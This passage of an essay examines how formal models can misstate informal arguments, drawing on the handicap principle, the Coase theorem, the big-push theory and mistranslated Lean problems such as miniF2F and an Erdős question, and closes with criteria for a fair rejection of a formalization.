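His silence affected other people's research. Biologists who believed that mathematics had confirmed the handicap principle measured how much signals harm the animals that produce them. Grafen's model depends on how much more an extra bit of display would harm a weak male than a strong one, and few researchers measured that difference. The economist Michael Spence had published nearly the same model in 1973 without needing a principle of waste. In his version, able job applicants reveal their ability by getting an education that less able applicants would find too expensive.

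The dispute is only partly settled. Theorists have worked out which conditions make signals honest, but according to Számadó and colleagues, the handicap principle is still the most common textbook explanation. Both sides of the argument about formalization can cite this case. The early models show that a formal version can fail because it leaves out the premise that matters, and Grafen's shows that a successful one can add credibility to a claim it doesn't support. Turner came to fear that his own theorems had had a similar effect.

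### The theorem that Coase did not want

The economist Ronald Coase considered the theorem named after him only a preliminary step. His 1960 article "The Problem of Social Cost" was about activities that harm other people. Economists had generally followed Arthur Pigou, who thought governments should tax such activities.

Suppose a rancher earns £30 a year from extra cattle, which do £50 of damage to a neighbouring farmer's crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, he gets rid of the cattle, because keeping them would lose him £20. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer can pay him £40 to get rid of them, and each is £10 better off than if the cattle had stayed. The rancher gets rid of the cattle in either case, so the law affects only who pays.

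Now suppose that negotiating and enforcing a deal costs £25. If the law lets cattle roam, a deal is no longer worth making, because it would save only £20. The cattle stay and the damage continues. The law now affects what happens to the cattle as well as who pays.

Economists call the £25 a transaction cost. In 1966 George Stigler, of the University of Chicago, gave the name "Coase theorem" to the result for a world without transaction costs. He had been at a dinner where Coase defended the idea to a room of Chicago economists, and according to Econlib he remembered the vote going from twenty to one against Coase to twenty-one to none in his favour. Medema (2021) finds only "kernels" of truth in the familiar account of how Coase reached his result, and says economists were confused for decades about what the result was.

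Coase's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), refers to the "infamous Coase Theorem, named and formulated by Stigler". Coase agreed with Stigler that people could question the theorem's domain but not its logic. He saw it as a "stepping stone" to studying economies with transaction costs. He thought it was useful because it undermined Pigou's approach, which economists had defended using theories that also left out these costs. If deals cost nothing, people could settle the damage among themselves and would not need Pigou's tax.

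Coase said his contribution to economics was to ask people to include in their analysis features so obvious that they tended to overlook them. The Coase theorem, as Stigler stated it, assumes there are no transaction costs, the feature Coase most wanted people to include. Stigler's version was therefore correct but about a different subject. The same was true of Russell's toy model in his debate with LeCun, who wanted to discuss what engineers would build.

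Coase could have said so sooner, but he wrote almost nothing about the theorem until 1988, more than twenty years after Stigler named it. By then economists had stated it in many different ways. Some allowed for small transaction costs but still claimed that the law makes no difference to the outcome, which the £25 example shows to be false.

Economists kept the theorem and also study transaction costs in their own right. Agreement about the theorem's scope settled the dispute, to the extent that it was settled. Coase only had to show that the theorem did not address his own question, not that Stigler had made a mistake.

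### Ideas that waited for a model

Coase's idea became famous in a form he thought incomplete. In *The Fall and Rise of Development Economics*, the economist Paul Krugman describes the opposite problem, in which good ideas fell out of use because nobody had put them into a form other economists would accept.

In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that a poor country might need a "big push", in which many industries start up at once. Suppose that ten factories, each making a different product, must each sell 1,000 items a year to break even. Existing customers would buy 600 of each product, and the wages each factory paid would add 50 sales of each product. A factory that opened alone would sell 650 items and fail, so no single investor would go first. If all ten opened together, each would sell 1,100 and make a profit.

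This depends on economies of scale, since a factory small enough to break even on 650 sales could open alone. Krugman says that economists at the time did not know how to put economies of scale into their formal models. Some development economists, notably Albert Hirschman, also refused to reduce a complicated world to simple models. Krugman recalls that by the time he was a student in the 1970s, their ideas seemed not so much wrong as meaningless.

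Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny finally published a formal version of the big push in 1989. Krugman, quoted in Monthly Review, wondered whether the theory's long slump had been necessary, since the model took only "three pages, two equations, and one diagram". He concludes that the old theory made good sense, but that economists could see this only by adopting the attitude rejected by Hirschman, whom he admires and calls a tragic hero.

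Joseph Stiglitz, another economist, disagreed with this history. He argues that the theory "never died" and that the rest of the world may not have noticed its absence from "the banks of the Charles", the river that runs past Harvard and MIT (Stiglitz, 1992). He suggests that such ideas helped shape policy in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If so, Krugman has shown that economists at a few leading universities ignored ideas without models, which is a smaller loss than he describes. That loss would still have mattered to anyone who needed to persuade those economists.

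Hirschman may have been right that every model would leave out something important, but colleagues who could not see the reasoning step by step stopped taking it seriously. Anyone who defends an argument by refusing to simplify it risks the same response. Chalmers reacted similarly when he asked for the argument about AI and received lists of considerations.

### When the original is already exact

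Even in mathematics, where informal statements are far more precise than those in an essay about AI, a formal version can misstate the original. Programs such as Lean can check every step of a proof, but someone first has to translate the problem into the program's language. If that translation is wrong, the program will still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

A translator can easily change what a problem means, even when copying it symbol by symbol. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones, so 2 − 3 is defined as 0. As a result, 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3 in Lean, instead of 2 as in ordinary arithmetic.

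In 2025 Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh re-examined miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 problems, many from school mathematics competitions. They found discrepancies between the formal and informal statements of more than half the problems. They counted simplifications as well as errors, so this doesn't mean that half of the formal problems were useless. But the rate is high for problems written to have one clear meaning.

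A discrepancy of this kind affected a result that year. The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked whether every sufficiently large number can be written as a sum of different powers of each of some chosen whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, if those bases satisfy a certain condition. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, proved that the answer is yes, working from a formal statement of the problem.

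The formal statement allowed the zeroth power of each base, which is always 1. A conjecture that Erdős published with three colleagues in 1996 excludes those 1s, which makes the problem much harder. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, because without the 1s a set of even bases could never produce an odd number. Aristotle's proof of the formal statement is correct but doesn't settle the 1996 conjecture. Erdős later posed the question without the condition about common factors, and it isn't clear whether he meant to allow the 1s in that version.

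Mathematicians could identify this difference within days because they only had to compare two short statements. Once someone points out that the formal version allows a zeroth power, readers can see that this matters without sharing Erdős's intuitions. Mathematicians can then add the missing condition to a new formal statement.

The rate for miniF2F doesn't apply directly to arguments about AI, because its translators had hundreds of problems to get through, while Carlsmith spent a whole report on one argument. But if careful people often change the meaning of a school competition problem, they can easily change the meaning of "goal" or "power". An originator's complaint that a formalizer has changed the argument is therefore unsurprising and deserves a check. Whether it can be checked depends largely on how the originator states it.

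### Signs of a fair rejection

The objectors in these cases did more than say that a formal version had missed the point:

| Objector | What was missing | What the objector offered | What the objector accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | A reason to think the definition covers all calculation by rule | A plan to start from axioms | Turing's definition |
| Zahavi | Males that adjust their displays to their condition | An account in words of how this keeps signals honest | Grafen's models |
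| Coase | The cost of making deals | The study of economies with such costs | Stigler's theorem, as a first step |

A fair rejection names the dropped premise or, as in Gödel's case, the missing argument, so the formalizer knows what to repair. The objector also offers a replacement, even a rough one, so that other people can judge whether it supports the original conclusion. Finally, the objector accepts some later version, which shows that he wasn't opposed to every precise version of his argument. Hirschman's objection, as Krugman reports it, doesn't meet this last condition. He objected to simplification itself, so no better model could have satisfied him.

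Someone could produce the first two signs by inventing a missing premise after seeing an unwelcome result. Zahavi's reply came after the early models had failed, so its timing doesn't rule this out. The better evidence is that the result changed when modellers let males adjust their displays and made the same display a greater burden on weak males than on strong ones. A formalizer who is told that a premise is missing can run the same test by adding it and checking whether the conclusion returns. If it doesn't, the premise wasn't what the argument needed, or wasn't enough on its own.

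Someone can be right to reject a model and still be wrong about something else. Zahavi had good grounds for rejecting the early models, but that did not make him right about waste. People also need to be as specific about what they accept as about what they reject. Coase said what he accepted in Stigler's theorem and where he thought it stopped being useful. If Zahavi had said which of his claims Grafen's models supported, biologists might have spent more of the next thirty years measuring how much a weak male would lose by cheating.
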